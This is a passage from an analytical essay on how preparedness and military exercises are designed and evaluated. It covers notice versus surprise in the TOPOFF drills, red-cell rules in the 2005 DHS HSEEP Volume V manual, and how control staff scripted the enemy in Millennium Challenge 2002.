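How long the surprise lasts depends on the attack. An explosion is obvious at once, though responders may not yet know whether it has spread radioactive material. Plague can spread unnoticed for days. In both cases, not knowing is most dangerous for the first people to treat the victims, like the rescuers who took plague home in the 2000 exercise. Frank Hoffman made this point about Chicago, where he expected everyone to arrive in protective suits instead of treating patients as if they had a cold. But by the time Denver's officials were arguing over the quarantine, everyone knew about the attack and most of the work remained.

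The second step holds for both exercises. In Chicago, crews timed the drive to the exercise site, then parked nearby. When their cue came, they waited as long as the drive had taken before appearing, which taught them nothing about reaching any other address. Denver's eight weeks of preparation were more useful, since a command centre and trained disaster teams would help in any epidemic. But they also meant the exercise tested a better-prepared department than the one terrorists would have found in March.

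The third step is only half right, because warning affects successes and failures differently. As an invented example, suppose half of all cities are ready for a plague outbreak. A ready city would pass 95 per cent of announced exercises and 90 per cent of no-notice ones. An unready city would pass 60 per cent of announced exercises, because it had time to rehearse, but only 20 per cent of no-notice ones.

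| Result | Chance the city is ready, announced exercise | Chance the city is ready, no-notice exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 61% | 82% |
| Fail | 11% | 11% |

The critics were right that passing an announced exercise shows little, but failing one is just as informative as failing a surprise exercise. Chicago's telephones became overloaded even though every hospital knew the exercise was coming, and there is no reason to think they would have coped better without warning. The warning is a reason to discount the successes, such as the distribution of antibiotics from the national stockpile, which went well according to the official summary. The hospitals' results also call for caution because, according to the summary, the exercise ended when much less than half of the infected population had come to the attention of the medical system.

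Advance warning can even make players look worse. According to the summary, many responders in Seattle "artificially had the knowledge" that the bomb was radioactive. The incident commander had to take precautions before rescue could begin, and hospital staff were not always told why the rescue had stopped and started. A crew that took the blast for an ordinary bomb would probably have reached the wounded sooner but contaminated itself. The warning therefore probably made Seattle look slower at rescue and better at protecting its firefighters than it would have been without notice.

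Comparing the two exercises can't show how much difference the warning made, because they differed in too many other ways. The attacks of September 2001 and the creation of the Department of Homeland Security came between them, and Chicago is much larger than Denver. The Justice Department also never published its full report on the first exercise. There is little research on exercise design in general. A 2025 rapid review for public health agencies, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found only 15 studies that met its criteria.

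### The organisers' reply

The official summary defends the open design as a way of learning in stages. Seminars came first, then a meeting of senior officials and finally the full exercise, and participants at every level said they found this very valuable. Agencies that would have to work together also got to know each other. Amanda Dory, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, had some reservations about TOPOFF 2 but agreed that these connections were a large part of the benefit. Theodore Macklin of the Department of Homeland Security told UPI that preliminary exercises in Chicago and Seattle had already helped the cities improve their emergency plans. Any gaps the cities fixed then would not appear in the results of the main exercise.

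Some defenders thought the critics had misunderstood what the exercise was for. Dave McIntyre of the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security, a former Army colonel, saw it as a chance to show responders what a good response looks like, and compared it with NATO's large annual manoeuvres in Europe. The law article *Too Strange to be Just Fiction* suggests that the organisers planned so much in advance because the country's emergency systems still needed basic work. Police chief John Timoney told CNN (2003) that rehearsals might shorten the chaos at the start of a major incident from eight or ten hours to two, though they do not remove it.

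This argument is persuasive for training. A learner in Denver who first discovers that the isolation rooms are full at 700 cases learns no more if the exercise starts unannounced on a Saturday. The argument is less persuasive for a test, and the homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, had called TOPOFF 2 "a test of our response capacity".

Seattle distributed leaflets so that residents would not be frightened by people in protective suits checking for radiation. After the next TOPOFF exercise, in New Jersey and Connecticut, critics again complained about the lack of surprise. Joseph King of John Jay College agreed with them that a drill differs from a real event, but said in a Reuters report in the NZ Herald that a surprise exercise was impractical because people would panic. The risk of panic is a good reason to tell residents that an exercise is coming, but a weaker reason to tell fire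 crews exactly where and when it will happen. Portsmouth had managed with a ten-day window, which still gave the chief time to arrange cover for ordinary fires.

### What secrecy changes

A no-notice exercise can show how quickly staff recognise that something is wrong, whether enough of them answer the phone and whether they put on masks before anyone tells them to. Real incidents sometimes test staff in the same way. In Government Executive's *Disaster Drills* (2006), Michael Hopmeier, a former adviser to the surgeon general, pointed to joy-riding teenagers who had driven past the guard posts of a military base. Guards expecting an exercise that morning would presumably have stopped the car. This kind of evidence comes mostly from the first hours, so organisers could get much of it from a short unannounced drill and then hold the five-day exercise on a published date.

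TOPOFF 2000 followed a script, even though the script was secret. In the Denver scenario, the terrorists had released the plague before play began. A real group might have watched the news, seen crowds queuing for antibiotics and attacked them. Nothing in the published accounts of TOPOFF 2000 suggests that anyone was assigned to consider such a move on the terrorists' behalf.

Although the Washington part of the exercise was as secret as the rest, control staff could still decide much of what happened. Controllers gave responders radiation readings that did not match the computer models. The National Response Team suggests they may have done so because of worries about public perception. Responders concluded from the readings that contamination was very limited, which left almost no clean-up to practise. The scenario then had the FBI find and raid the terrorists' bomb workshop at about four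 on Monday afternoon. Two bombs had already gone off, one on Saturday and one on Sunday, so bomb-makers who could choose their own moves might have left on Sunday night.

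## The 2005 US manual for exercises with a red cell

The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume V* (2005), published five years after TOPOFF 2000, covers "prevention exercises" in which a red cell, which it calls a red team, chooses the adversary's moves. It describes an "unscripted move-countermove exercise environment" within the same doctrine that relies on the MSEL.

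The department may never have finished Volume V. The chapter on discussion-based exercises contains only a note that it is "To Be Developed at a Future Date". The appendix on handling sensitive information contains only "TBD", and one cross-reference reads "See the XXX". A section on functional exercises with a red team appears in the table of contents but not in the text. The copy in circulation is in the Internet Archive, and no government site seems to hold one. Volume V is therefore better evidence of what federal planners intended than of how their exercises worked.

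In a prevention exercise, the players try to discover and stop a plot before the attack. They include police officers, security staff and intelligence analysts, many of whom work at fusion centres, where state and local agencies share information. By the time a response exercise begins, the attackers have usually made their important choices, so a script can record them. In a prevention exercise, the plotters can still change their target, date or members, and the players need to notice any change.

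### From the adversary's profile to the critical path

The department created the "Universal Adversary", a set of fictional terrorist groups based on the known motives, methods and organisation of real ones, so that planners could portray a realistic threat without revealing intelligence. The groups were of five types: anti-globalisation, right-wing, environmental and animal-rights, global jihadist, and lone actors or small groups. Planners choose the type closest to the local threat and adapt its profile. An adviser then briefs the red cell, whose members learn the biographies of the people they will play.

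Timothy Riecker, an emergency-preparedness consultant, objects in his blog post *The Universal Adversary Mindset* (2020) that past behaviour is a poor guide to what an adversary will do next. Of 225 attacks that the manual attributes to jihadist groups between 1998 and 2004, 141 were bombings. A red cell that stays in character will therefore tend to choose a bomb, and the players, who receive public background on the same group, will tend to look for one. The red cell can still adapt to what the players do, but it is less likely to surprise them.

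The ground truth comes next and includes the timeline of the plot, the local threat, and the members of the group and their relationships. In a scripted exercise, this document mainly stops controllers from contradicting one another. When a red cell is playing, both sides' moves also create facts that nobody planned. If the red cell hires a van on Tuesday, a controller who plays the hire company on Wednesday has to know its number plate. The ground truth advisor keeps track of these new facts and checks every unscripted inject before it goes out.

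The attack tree is a diagram of the adversary's plot, from the intention to do harm to a successful attack. It shows the adversary's options at each decision, with their likelihood and consequences. Jackson and McKay's failure trees instead show how a response can break down. Planners use the attack tree to set objectives by asking which options they are most likely to face and which they are least able to stop.

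Planners still use the MSEL to deliver intelligence reports, emails and telephone calls, but they fill it from the start with contingent events that match different branches of the tree. These events allow for either side taking another route, whereas the contingency injects in the 2020 doctrine give players who have missed a step another chance. If the red cell could approach either of two suppliers, for example, the list might hold a tip-off from each, and control staff would send the one from the supplier it approached.

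Finally, planners mark on the tree the route they expect the exercise to take, which the department calls the planned critical path. During play, control staff can plot the actual moves and countermoves on the same tree, and evaluators compare the two routes afterwards. At the water utility, a prevention exercise would cover the weeks before anyone touches the chlorine. Part of the comparison might look like this.

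| Decision | Planned path (illustration) | What the players do | Path taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to get a password | The red cell rings the help desk, posing as the contractor | The help desk rings the contractor back to check | The red cell gets nothing and turns to a former employee |
| When to log in | Saturday, on the contractor's account | Nothing, because nobody watches for weekend logins | Saturday, on the former employee's old account |
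| How to reach the dosing equipment | Through the office network | The fusion centre connects the help-desk call with a similar one elsewhere, and the utility unplugs the link | The red cell starts asking guards about deliveries |

The department treats points where the players pushed the red cell off its planned path as possible good practice, and points where they failed to stop it as possible weaknesses. The help desk's call would therefore count in the utility's favour and the unwatched login against it. This solves a problem in the scripted exercise, where the head of IT disconnected the plant and the evaluator had no good way to record that as a success.

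Evaluators still need to learn why the path changed. The red cell might have given up on the help desk because a safety controller interrupted the call, or because somebody had a better idea. Its members write a report after each operation, which should answer many of these questions. Evaluators also can't use the planned path to work out what the red cell would have done if the help desk had been careless, because the plan contains only what the planners expected.

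### Why planners cannot write every branch

Suppose the attack tree has five decisions with three options at each. The adversary can take 3⁵ = 243 paths through it. If the players can either notice or miss each move, every step has six possible outcomes and the exercise can unfold in 6⁵ = 7,776 ways.

Many of those paths share their opening moves, so the list would not need a separate script for each. It would need one entry for every move the adversary could make after every possible history:

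3 × (1 + 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296) = 4,665

The TOPOFF 2 script listed more than 800 events in 200 pages. At the same number of events per page, a script for this much smaller plot would fill nearly 1,200 pages, and a single run of the exercise would use five of its entries.

Planners could shorten the list by making each move depend only on the adversary's previous move and the players' response to it. The intruder then couldn't use anything learned earlier, but 75 entries would be enough, three for the first decision and 18 for each of the other four.

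They could also make the adversary's choices themselves, writing one reply to each sequence of player responses. With two possible responses at each step, the list needs only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 entries, which is quite practical. This is an ordinary branching script, and with five possible responses at each step it grows to 781 entries. The people choosing the adversary's replies would also know the players' plans.

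A live red cell avoids most of this writing because it makes each choice during the exercise. Over five decisions it makes five moves, and nobody has to prepare the other 4,660. Control staff add supporting injects as they go. If the red cell approaches a former employee, a SimCell controller can phone the police as that employee, once the ground truth advisor has confirmed that the call fits the established facts. Controllers can still draw on the contingent events prepared beforehand, but those events no longer have to cover every possible move.

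The planners still choose the group, its motives and abilities, and the period over which the plot unfolds. They can also choose the target, or leave that to the red cell. If they settle two of the five decisions in advance, the red cell has 3³ = 27 paths left instead of 243. Choosing the target in advance may be sensible, since a county that wants to test its water security gains little from a red cell that attacks the airport. But the exercise then doesn't test whether the county would have recognised the right target.

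Volume V also describes a cheaper exercise in which the defenders plan an attack on themselves. An expert on the adversary briefs the participants, who work alone or in groups of up to eight. The planners give them a type of target and weapon, and the participants work out the rest from their knowledge of local procedures. They then return to their normal roles and search each plan for points where those procedures would have detected or stopped it.

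Planners can give these groups a simplified attack tree to save time. The Department of Homeland Security warns that this often makes them less creative, because they follow the branches instead of inventing new ones. So a written list of options can narrow the adversary's choices even when following it is optional.

### What the red cell may know

A red cell that has read the players' plans can avoid every patrol and pick the one unguarded door. It would expose weaknesses that an outsider might never find, but its success would be weak evidence of an outsider's chances. Volume V tries to prevent this by controlling what each side learns.

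| Rule | What it protects |
|---|---|
| The red cell researches its targets from public sources only | The test of what an outsider could find out. The list of sources also shows which public information the target ought to restrict |
| Red-cell members attend no more planning conferences after the first. Their leader may present their own operations at a later one but hears nothing else of substance | The players' plans and abilities, which would give the red cell an unrealistic advantage |
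| A liaison on the planning team deals with the red cell | The planners' other discussions, since the red cell can settle safety and transport without joining them |
| The operations chief fits the red cell's operations into the MSEL | The expected player actions on the list, which would tell the red cell how the defenders are likely to respond |
| The red cell reports first on the daily conference call, then leaves | News of what the players have discovered |
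| Players receive only public background on the adversary and no warning of particular operations | The test of whether they can recognise the plot for themselves |
| The ground truth advisor vets every unscripted inject | The consistency of the facts that both sides rely on |

The red cell must leave the daily call early, so it can adapt only to what it has seen for itself and what its controllers choose to tell it. A real intruder would notice that a password had stopped working, but would not hear an analyst explain how she had traced it. If the red cell stayed on the line, it could react to discoveries that no intruder would know about.

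Other passages in the manual weaken the barrier. The red cell's handbook contains the ground truth, including the scenario timeline, so red-cell members may learn how the planners expect the plot to develop. Members of the planning team may also serve as red-cell operatives. The handbook's target information is supposed to be only what the red cell has gathered from open sources, but an appendix lets planners compile the target file themselves from blueprints and security plans. The same appendix recommends that people who know the players' procedures in detail help plan the red cell's operations.

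These exceptions may have practical reasons, such as letting somebody who knows the building keep the red cell away from dangerous machinery. But the exceptions change what the result means. A red cell that has studied the blueprints is closer to an employee with a grudge than to a stranger, and evaluators should describe it that way.

The operations chief has to know about both sides. This person oversees the scenario, keeps the red cell apart from the other planners, places its operations in the MSEL and typically also acts as ground truth advisor. Combining these jobs makes it easier to keep the story consistent, but it also gives one person several ways to influence the result, such as delaying an operation or rejecting an awkward new fact, and neither team can notice. Control staff had already overruled a red cell in a large military exercise in 2002.

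### How freely the red cell can react

The department describes red cells that act in the field as "reactive and thinking", but its procedure makes them react slowly. Each operation starts as a proposal that names the exercise objective it will test. Planners review the proposals by the midterm conference and the detailed orders at the final conference, both before play begins. Red-cell members, safety controllers and evaluators must have the final order at least 48 hours before the operation. On the day, the red cell waits near the site until the senior controller in the SimCell gives a "GO".

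Within an operation, members can improvise. Someone asking a guard about deliveries can change the subject if the guard becomes suspicious. Afterwards the red cell discusses how the result might affect its later operations. But a change to the operation itself has to wait for a new order, so the choice of operation depends on information that is at least two days old. In the notation used earlier for free play, *b*(*t*) = *P*(*G*, *H*(*t*)) becomes:

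*b*(*t*) = *P*(*G*, *H*(*t* − 48 hours))

If the red cell wrote every order after seeing the result of the previous operation, it could run about ten operations in three weeks. A real intruder who lost an account could try another within hours. The delay between operations matters less for a plot that takes months to prepare, which is the kind the manual was written for.

The red cell is supposed to carry out its attack, but it must also create "abundant opportunities for significant interaction" with the players. The department suggests that its members behave suspiciously enough for the public to report them, or ask security staff about their precautions. A real plotter would do as little of this as possible. Without such behaviour, the players might spend three weeks with nothing to find, leaving the organisers nothing to evaluate.

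These extra contacts make detection look easier than it is. Suppose each contact has an independent 20 per cent chance of being reported. A plotter who makes three contacts has a 51 per cent chance of going unreported (0.8³), while a red cell that makes ten has an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰). Detecting the red cell therefore does not show that players would detect the plotter. Evaluators can learn more by counting the contacts and estimating the chance that someone reports a given contact. They could then calculate the chance of detecting an adversary who makes fewer contacts, though those contacts might also be harder to spot.

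Live operations do have an advantage in adjudication. When the red cell asks a guard about deliveries, the guard either reports the conversation or forgets it, and nobody in the SimCell has to decide which is more plausible. Any report then either reaches the fusion centre or gets stuck on someone's desk. A tabletop discussion would probably skip both possibilities.

### What this kind of exercise costs

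The most obvious drawback of an exercise with a red cell is the time it takes. According to the Department of Homeland Security, a drill at one fusion centre might need two hours of play, while a functional exercise with a red cell, several police agencies and private companies might need three weeks. Staff have to keep doing their real jobs throughout. The department also prefers to end such an exercise only after the players have met the objectives. This preserves some of the certainty of a script, but organisers can't be sure how long they will need people.

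Planning also takes longer. Four conferences are typically enough for a prevention exercise, but the manual allows for six, including one for the red cell's operations and one for the MSEL. Planners have to keep the ground truth, the attack tree, the MSEL and the red cell's orders consistent, so a late change to one may mean changing the others. The SimCell may also need more staff than in a response exercise. The federal operations centre of the time brought together 35 agencies, and controllers would have to speak convincingly for most of them because they would not be playing.

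Senior managers often join the planning team, which bars them from playing. Prevention exercises, however, require managers to make decisions that affect the rest of play. A deputy can take over, but then the exercise tests the deputy's judgement, and the organisation learns less about how the usual decision-maker would act.

Safety is a larger problem than in an exercise where the adversary exists only on paper. The red cell may meet on-duty police officers carrying loaded weapons, which organisers may be unable to inspect first. Some people it encounters, such as shopkeepers and security guards, may not know about the exercise. Red-cell members therefore carry no weapons, real or simulated, and must not threaten anyone, drive erratically or provoke a chase. A safety controller, ideally a police officer, stays close by, and anyone involved can call a time-out.

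If an officer challenges red-cell members, they stop playing, identify themselves and show a letter or coded badge. This is necessary, but it ends free play at a critical moment. The exercise can show whether an officer notices a suspicious visitor and decides to ask questions, but controllers would have to invent whether the visitor would have talked his way past, or whether his accomplices would have brought the attack forward when he failed to return.

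### Whether anyone used the manual

No report of an exercise run under Volume V seems to have been published. In the month before the manual's date, the Department of Homeland Security's *HSEEP E-Newsletter* (2005) reported on revisions to the series but did not mention a fifth volume. When the department reissued the series in 2007, the prefaces to *HSEEP Volume I* (2007) and *HSEEP Volume II* (2007) described the later volumes as II to IV. That December, *The CIP Report* (2007), a George Mason University newsletter, said that to comply with HSEEP, organisations had to plan and conduct exercises according to Volumes I to III.

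Some of the manual's ideas probably reached real exercises. Volume V takes its definition of a red team from the department's published answers to questions about TOPOFF 3, the 2005 exercise in New Jersey and Connecticut. In June 2006, six months after the manual, the Department of Homeland Security (2006) announced that it had completed a four-day command post exercise for TOPOFF 4, which it described as an effort "to prevent and respond to" a simulated attack. This suggests that the exercise covered prevention, but it doesn't show that a red cell was free to choose its moves.

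Riecker recalls that the Universal Adversary programme supported exercises on both preventing and responding to terrorism. By 2020 he was hearing less and less about it and asked his readers whether it still existed. He wanted to keep the idea and extend it to natural hazards, so that planners would imagine disasters unlike the last one.

The lack of published results is only weak evidence that nobody ran such exercises. Volume V lists after-action reports among the documents that organisers should protect, and a police force that had missed a simulated plot would have good reason not to publicise the failure. But secrecy also means outsiders can't tell whether the method worked. The manual contains no trial or case study showing that a red cell found weaknesses a script had missed, or that the barrier held for three weeks.

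The 2020 edition of the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* keeps the method's ground truth document and ground truth advisor. Its definition of ground truth repeats most of the 2005 wording, but the edition omits the reference to an "unscripted move-countermove exercise environment". The advisor still keeps the scenario consistent, but the job description no longer includes tracking how an adversary and the players change it. The list of control posts has no equivalent of the red cell's leader or liaison.

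The 2005 manual restricted the ground truth to controllers, evaluators and the red cell. The 2020 edition lists the ground truth's distribution as "All Participants", so a planner who followed that entry literally would give the players the facts they were supposed to discover.

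## Millennium Challenge 2002: free play cut short

Continuing an exercise until the players have met its objectives, the approach preferred in Volume V, is difficult if the red cell wins first. That had already happened in 2002, in the largest joint experiment the US armed forces had ever held. Most of the evidence comes from two documents. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret memo dated three days before the exercise ended, the retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper described how control staff had restricted the red cell he led. The organisers' account is U.S. Joint Forces Command's 752-page *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, which came out in 2012. The Pentagon released part of the memo later, eleven years after it was requested and after five agencies had reviewed it, according to the National Security Archive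 (2024), which campaigns for access to government records.

### A concept to test and troops to train

Congress had ordered an exercise combining live troops with computer simulation. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to fight together, ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002 with more than 13,500 people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* put the cost at $250 million. Troops, ships and aircraft moved at nine live sites, while staff at 17 other sites fought the rest of the war in 42 linked simulations. Those figures come from the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a press briefing held a month after the exercise.

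The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that US forces could finish a campaign in weeks rather than months. Commanders would rely on an "operational net assessment", a shared picture of the enemy's politics, economy and forces, which they hoped to use to predict the enemy's reaction to each move. In the scenario, set in 2007, a rogue general held the south of a Gulf state and several disputed islands. The players commanded the American force, called Blue, and Van Riper played the general.

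General William Kernan, the head of the command, told reporters on 18 July, "This is free play," and added that the red cell could win. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) reproduces the remark from Army Times. Van Riper had reason to want that said in public. Micah Zenko, who studies red teams, wrote in War on the Rocks that the command had told Congress a 2001 exercise supported its concepts. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next one would be "a free play and honest exercise".

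The barrier between the two sides was at least as strict as the one Volume V later recommended. Van Riper had no access to Blue's information. Technicians had disconnected his computer from the control staff's data, and filters on the simulation screens removed anything his own forces could not have seen. He even hid his plans from the diplomat playing his head of state.

### The strike of 27 July

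On 25 July Blue and its partners gave the general until 10 a.m. Eastern time on the 27th to meet eight conditions. Van Riper assumed Blue would attack at the deadline. On the 26th, about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react. The next morning a second group of Blue's amphibious ships came through the strait, and he decided to strike first with aircraft, ships and missiles. Blue was good at intercepting radio and telephone traffic, so couriers carried his most sensitive orders and control towers signalled aircraft with flashing lights.

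Nate Jones, who had requested the memo, gives the losses as 19 ships in ten minutes, including the aircraft carrier, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. The memo's ship-by-ship assessment came from a retired naval officer with thirty years' experience of surface warfare, but control staff overruled him. They counted four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that they had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". The dates in the memo run on without a break, which suggests that control staff restored the ships and carried on without replaying the opening.

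### Limits on the red cell

Control staff restricted the red cell before as well as after the strike. These are the main limits, with the reasons the staff gave at the time.

| When | Limit | Reason given | Who attests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 days before play | No mines and no attacks on ships as they arrived | Blue could not change its orders during that interval | Van Riper |
| First two days | No concealing whether the general was acting for his government | Blue's civilian officials had real work to do | Van Riper |
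| From the start, 21:00 to 09:00 | No significant offensive except in response to Blue | Too few staff to run Blue's side around the clock | Van Riper |
| 27 July | Terrorists may not shoot down an airliner in Blue's service | The computer handling Blue's deployment had no memory to spare | Van Riper |
| From 29 July | Air-defence radars to switch on so that Blue can destroy them, and off if that fails | Blue had not prepared the way for landings that real units were about to carry out | Van Riper, quoting the orders |
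| 29 July and 1 August | No nerve gas | Out of character for the general; later, Blue's response would have been too secret for the exercise | Van Riper; Kernan and a colleague confirm the ban |
| 5 August | Troops on two of four disputed islands to surrender | Blue could not assemble a strong enough force to attack all four | Van Riper |
| 5 to 9 August | Control staff to script the general's whereabouts each day until Blue kills him | Blue's sensors could not find him | Van Riper |

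The airliner was event 12468 on the MSEL. The red cell had to request it, and control staff had to approve it. Control staff also rewrote the night rule twice. Under the 29 July version, Blue could start a land battle at night but the red cell could not.

The orders about air defences show how closely control staff were now managing the war. In one message, they told the red cell to have its radars "illuminate and absorb expected BLUE strikes" until a set hour, after which staff would turn off whatever was left. In another that evening, they noted that a radar still working near the paratroopers' route would probably have to be turned off too. Blue's transport aircraft flew the following night.

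Almost everything in the table comes from one witness, who had a grievance. But the command's final report supports his main point. It concluded that the red cell's free play was eventually "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. In September 2002, Kernan had told reporters, "We did not preconceive anything."

### What the memo changes in the usual story

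According to the memo, the night rule, the ban on attacking arriving ships and the limits on deception all came before the strike. That does not fit the common story that the Pentagon rigged a free game once it had lost. Jones writes that after the restoration the red cell could not initiate combat but Blue could. In the memo, that rule covers only the hours from 21:00 to 09:00, and a similar one had applied from the start.

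Van Riper writes that his small boats, fishing vessels, pirates and midget submarines had "minimal effects", though accounts of the exercise often feature swarms of small boats. A reporter at the September briefing said Van Riper had attributed most of the losses to cruise missiles. Control staff restored all but four of the sunken ships.

On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions directly to the officer playing Van Riper's chief of staff, which left Van Riper commander in name only. He told Jones that he gave up the command and stayed on as an adviser. He did not storm out, and he signed the memo as the red cell's "Senior Mentor".

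### The command's case

General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the best-known argument for restoring the fleet. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a commentary that pairs each complaint with the command's reply, quotes him as saying that if he died on the first day he would "sit there for the next 13 days doing nothing". Restoring him, he argued, would yield 13 more days of experiment. By the memo's dates the strike came on the fourth day, but his point holds. An unnamed officer put it more bluntly in a New York Times report carried by Dawn: "You can't stop the entire game when one side gets too clever." He added that control staff had constrained both sides.

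Kernan could not delay the landing of the live forces. He had C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours of an exercise lasting about 17 days, because the services needed them for the war in Afghanistan and for patrols over the United States. Kernan said that if an enemy had contaminated the landing area with nerve gas, a real commander would have waited for it to clear or landed elsewhere. He could do neither, because the aircraft had to go back and the troops could only land in approved training areas. The ban on gas therefore protected Blue from a problem that the exercise's schedule had made worse than it would be in war, but it also meant that nobody learned how Blue would have coped.

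Kernan's main defence was that Millennium Challenge was primarily an experiment. An experiment tests a hypothesis about the future, whereas in an exercise units practise what they already know and evaluators compare them with a standard. Kernan said Van Riper had judged the event as an exercise, and from that perspective "an awful lot of what he had to say was valid". He also regretted having used the words "free play".

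The distinction helps the command less than Kernan suggested. Organisers can script a training exercise and still train people, but a test of a hypothesis has to allow the hypothesis to fail. The command knew this, and DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, an official news story from before the event, reports that Kernan expected some of the things under test to fail. One of the speakers at the July briefing, quoted in *VI. Description of war games in general* (2006), was dismissive of experiments in which nothing fails: "You've just validated a known concept."

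Major General Dean Cash, who designed the experiment, had a better answer. He distinguished an opposing force, which creates the conditions a unit has to deal with, from a red team, which attacks an idea from the day somebody writes it down. At the Army's National Training Center, which he had commanded, individual enemy soldiers act freely but their commander does not. On this view, the command had given Van Riper the opposing force's job and he wanted to do the red team's. That division would have been reasonable if the players and the public had known about it. But Kernan had advertised an enemy who could win, and the command's own experiment plan defined success partly as validating the concept, which required such an enemy.

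### Real weakness or fault in the simulation

The command also argued that the fleet the red cell beat would never have been so close to shore in a real operation. The live ships had to keep to sea lanes reserved for training, and the simulation moved the rest of the fleet to match. This put ships that would normally fight from beyond the horizon within sight of land. Kernan said nobody had noticed the problem until the attack. Staff had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems, which had been firing at airliners and merchant vessels.

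Van Riper's memo deals with part of this. A fault in the linked simulations had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, so the retired naval officer removed every hit by such a missile and counted again. The fleet then lost one fewer ship, because the cruiser *Antietam* survived. The recount is a useful check, but it does not cover missiles fired from ships or land, and the fleet's position and missing defences may have mattered a great deal against those.

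Other faults favoured Blue. It fired 67 more ballistic missile interceptors than would have existed in 2007, even if the manufacturer had delivered a year early. Van Riper advised against drawing any conclusions from Blue's missile defence.

Blue's staff had the net assessment but no idea that the strike was coming, a finding that does not depend on where the ships were. Cash, who could see both sides, knew it was coming. He said Blue's commander knew too, because he had a feel for it from talking with other commanders. Cash said of the assessment as a tool for seeing everything, "Well, obviously, it failed." The command learned this during the few days when the red cell could still choose when to attack.

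### An enemy that helps

After 29 July the red cell's moves did not follow a script in the sense of a timeline finished beforehand. Control staff kept watching what Blue did and adjusted the enemy to suit. In the notation used earlier, the design became:

*b*(*t*) = *C*(*E*, *H*(*t*))

*E* is the next event on the timetable, such as the parachute landing, and *H*(*t*) is again the history of play. *C* is the control staff's choice of an enemy move that allows *E* to happen. Van Riper describes most of the later fighting as "built backward" from a conclusion the control staff wanted.

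Against a competent opponent, Blue's mistakes should make matters worse for Blue, but this enemy grew weaker each time Blue failed. Blue had not destroyed the air defences, so the radars came on. It could not find the general, so control staff supplied his location. It was too weak to take four islands, so two of them surrendered. Staff do the same on a small scale when they use a contingency inject to remind a player of a forgotten step. If they do it for every important event, a good force and a poor one reach the same result on the same day, and an evaluator can't tell them apart by whether they won.

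Some results are useful even if the enemy on the ground was following orders. The commander planned the landings from a C-17 in flight, in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders, and was out of communication for only about 15 minutes. This suggests that the communications equipment worked in the exercise, but doesn't show how it would perform against an enemy that tried to jam it.

If Van Riper is right, the net assessment also got credit for an operation that was based on a hint from the control staff. On 1 August Blue's commander cited a special-forces operation against a terrorist group as evidence that the net assessment worked. Van Riper writes that the information had come directly from special-operations staff in the control group, who later worked backwards to connect the operation with the assessment's database. In September Cash described what seems to be the same decision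 to reporters as an example of a commander persuaded by the net assessment.

### When an early win cancels the timetable

The command had promised that the enemy could act freely, and had also promised thousands of people that certain events would take place on set dates. It could keep both promises only if the enemy did not win early, so cutting free play short did not require bad faith.

The conflict grows as the red cell becomes more capable. If the red cell has a 5 per cent chance each day of a victory large enough to cancel the rest of the exercise, a landing planned for the seventh day has a 74 per cent chance of going ahead (0.95⁶), and one planned for the fourteenth has a 51 per cent chance (0.95¹³). With a stronger red cell, whose daily chance is 10 per cent, those figures fall to 53 and 25 per cent. Organisers who have booked aircraft will therefore feel the most pressure to restrain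 the strongest red cells, even though they could learn more from them than from weaker ones.

The simplest remedy is to stop the exercise when the fleet is lost. The evaluator can then report that this fleet lost to this strike in this simulation, without having to account for later rulings. But that is a single observation, and it provides no evidence about the landings, the command aircraft or anything else scheduled for later. According to Zenko, whom Jones interviewed, about a fifth of the forces were training live, which would be some 2,700 people. If the exercise had stopped, they would have had to go home or continue training after the simulated war had ended.

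A second possibility is to reset openly and replay. Control staff record the defeat as the result, announce what they are changing, and run the same phase again with the red cell as free as before. Kernan himself said the advantage of simulation was that staff can stop, "re-cock" and repeat an event until they have the data they need. Staff could also have settled the argument about the ships naturally this way, by moving them back over the horizon, repairing their defences and repeating the strike.

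An invented example illustrates how much that could matter. Before play, an evaluator thinks the fleet is equally likely to be vulnerable or safe. In a sound simulation, a vulnerable fleet would lose to such a strike 80 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent. But the simulation has a 50 per cent chance of containing a fault that sinks any fleet.

| What the evaluator sees | Chance that the fleet is vulnerable |
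|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The fleet loses, and the simulation may be faulty | 62% |
| The fleet loses again after staff repair the fault | 93% |
| The fleet survives after staff repair the fault | 27% |
| Only a Blue victory that control staff guaranteed | 50% |

So the possible fault made the original defeat weaker evidence, but not worthless. One honest replay would have been informative whatever its result, but the evaluator learns nothing from a guaranteed victory.

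In a replay, Blue's staff already know about the strike, so the second run measures how well they respond to a warning. A fresh staff would avoid this problem. If the aim is to find out what Blue should have done differently, the original staff can play again, provided the red cell may also change its plan. The evaluator can then make the comparison that policy regret requires, in which Blue acts differently and the enemy responds to the change.

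Restoring the ships in Millennium Challenge was defensible, and the remaining days could still have tested the concept if the red cell had kept its freedom. Van Riper gives his most serious rating, a "very significant" effect on the assessment, to the loss of a thinking enemy after 29 July and to the accumulated scripting. Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, write that teachers of wargaming have long used the event as an example of how not to design or run a wargame.

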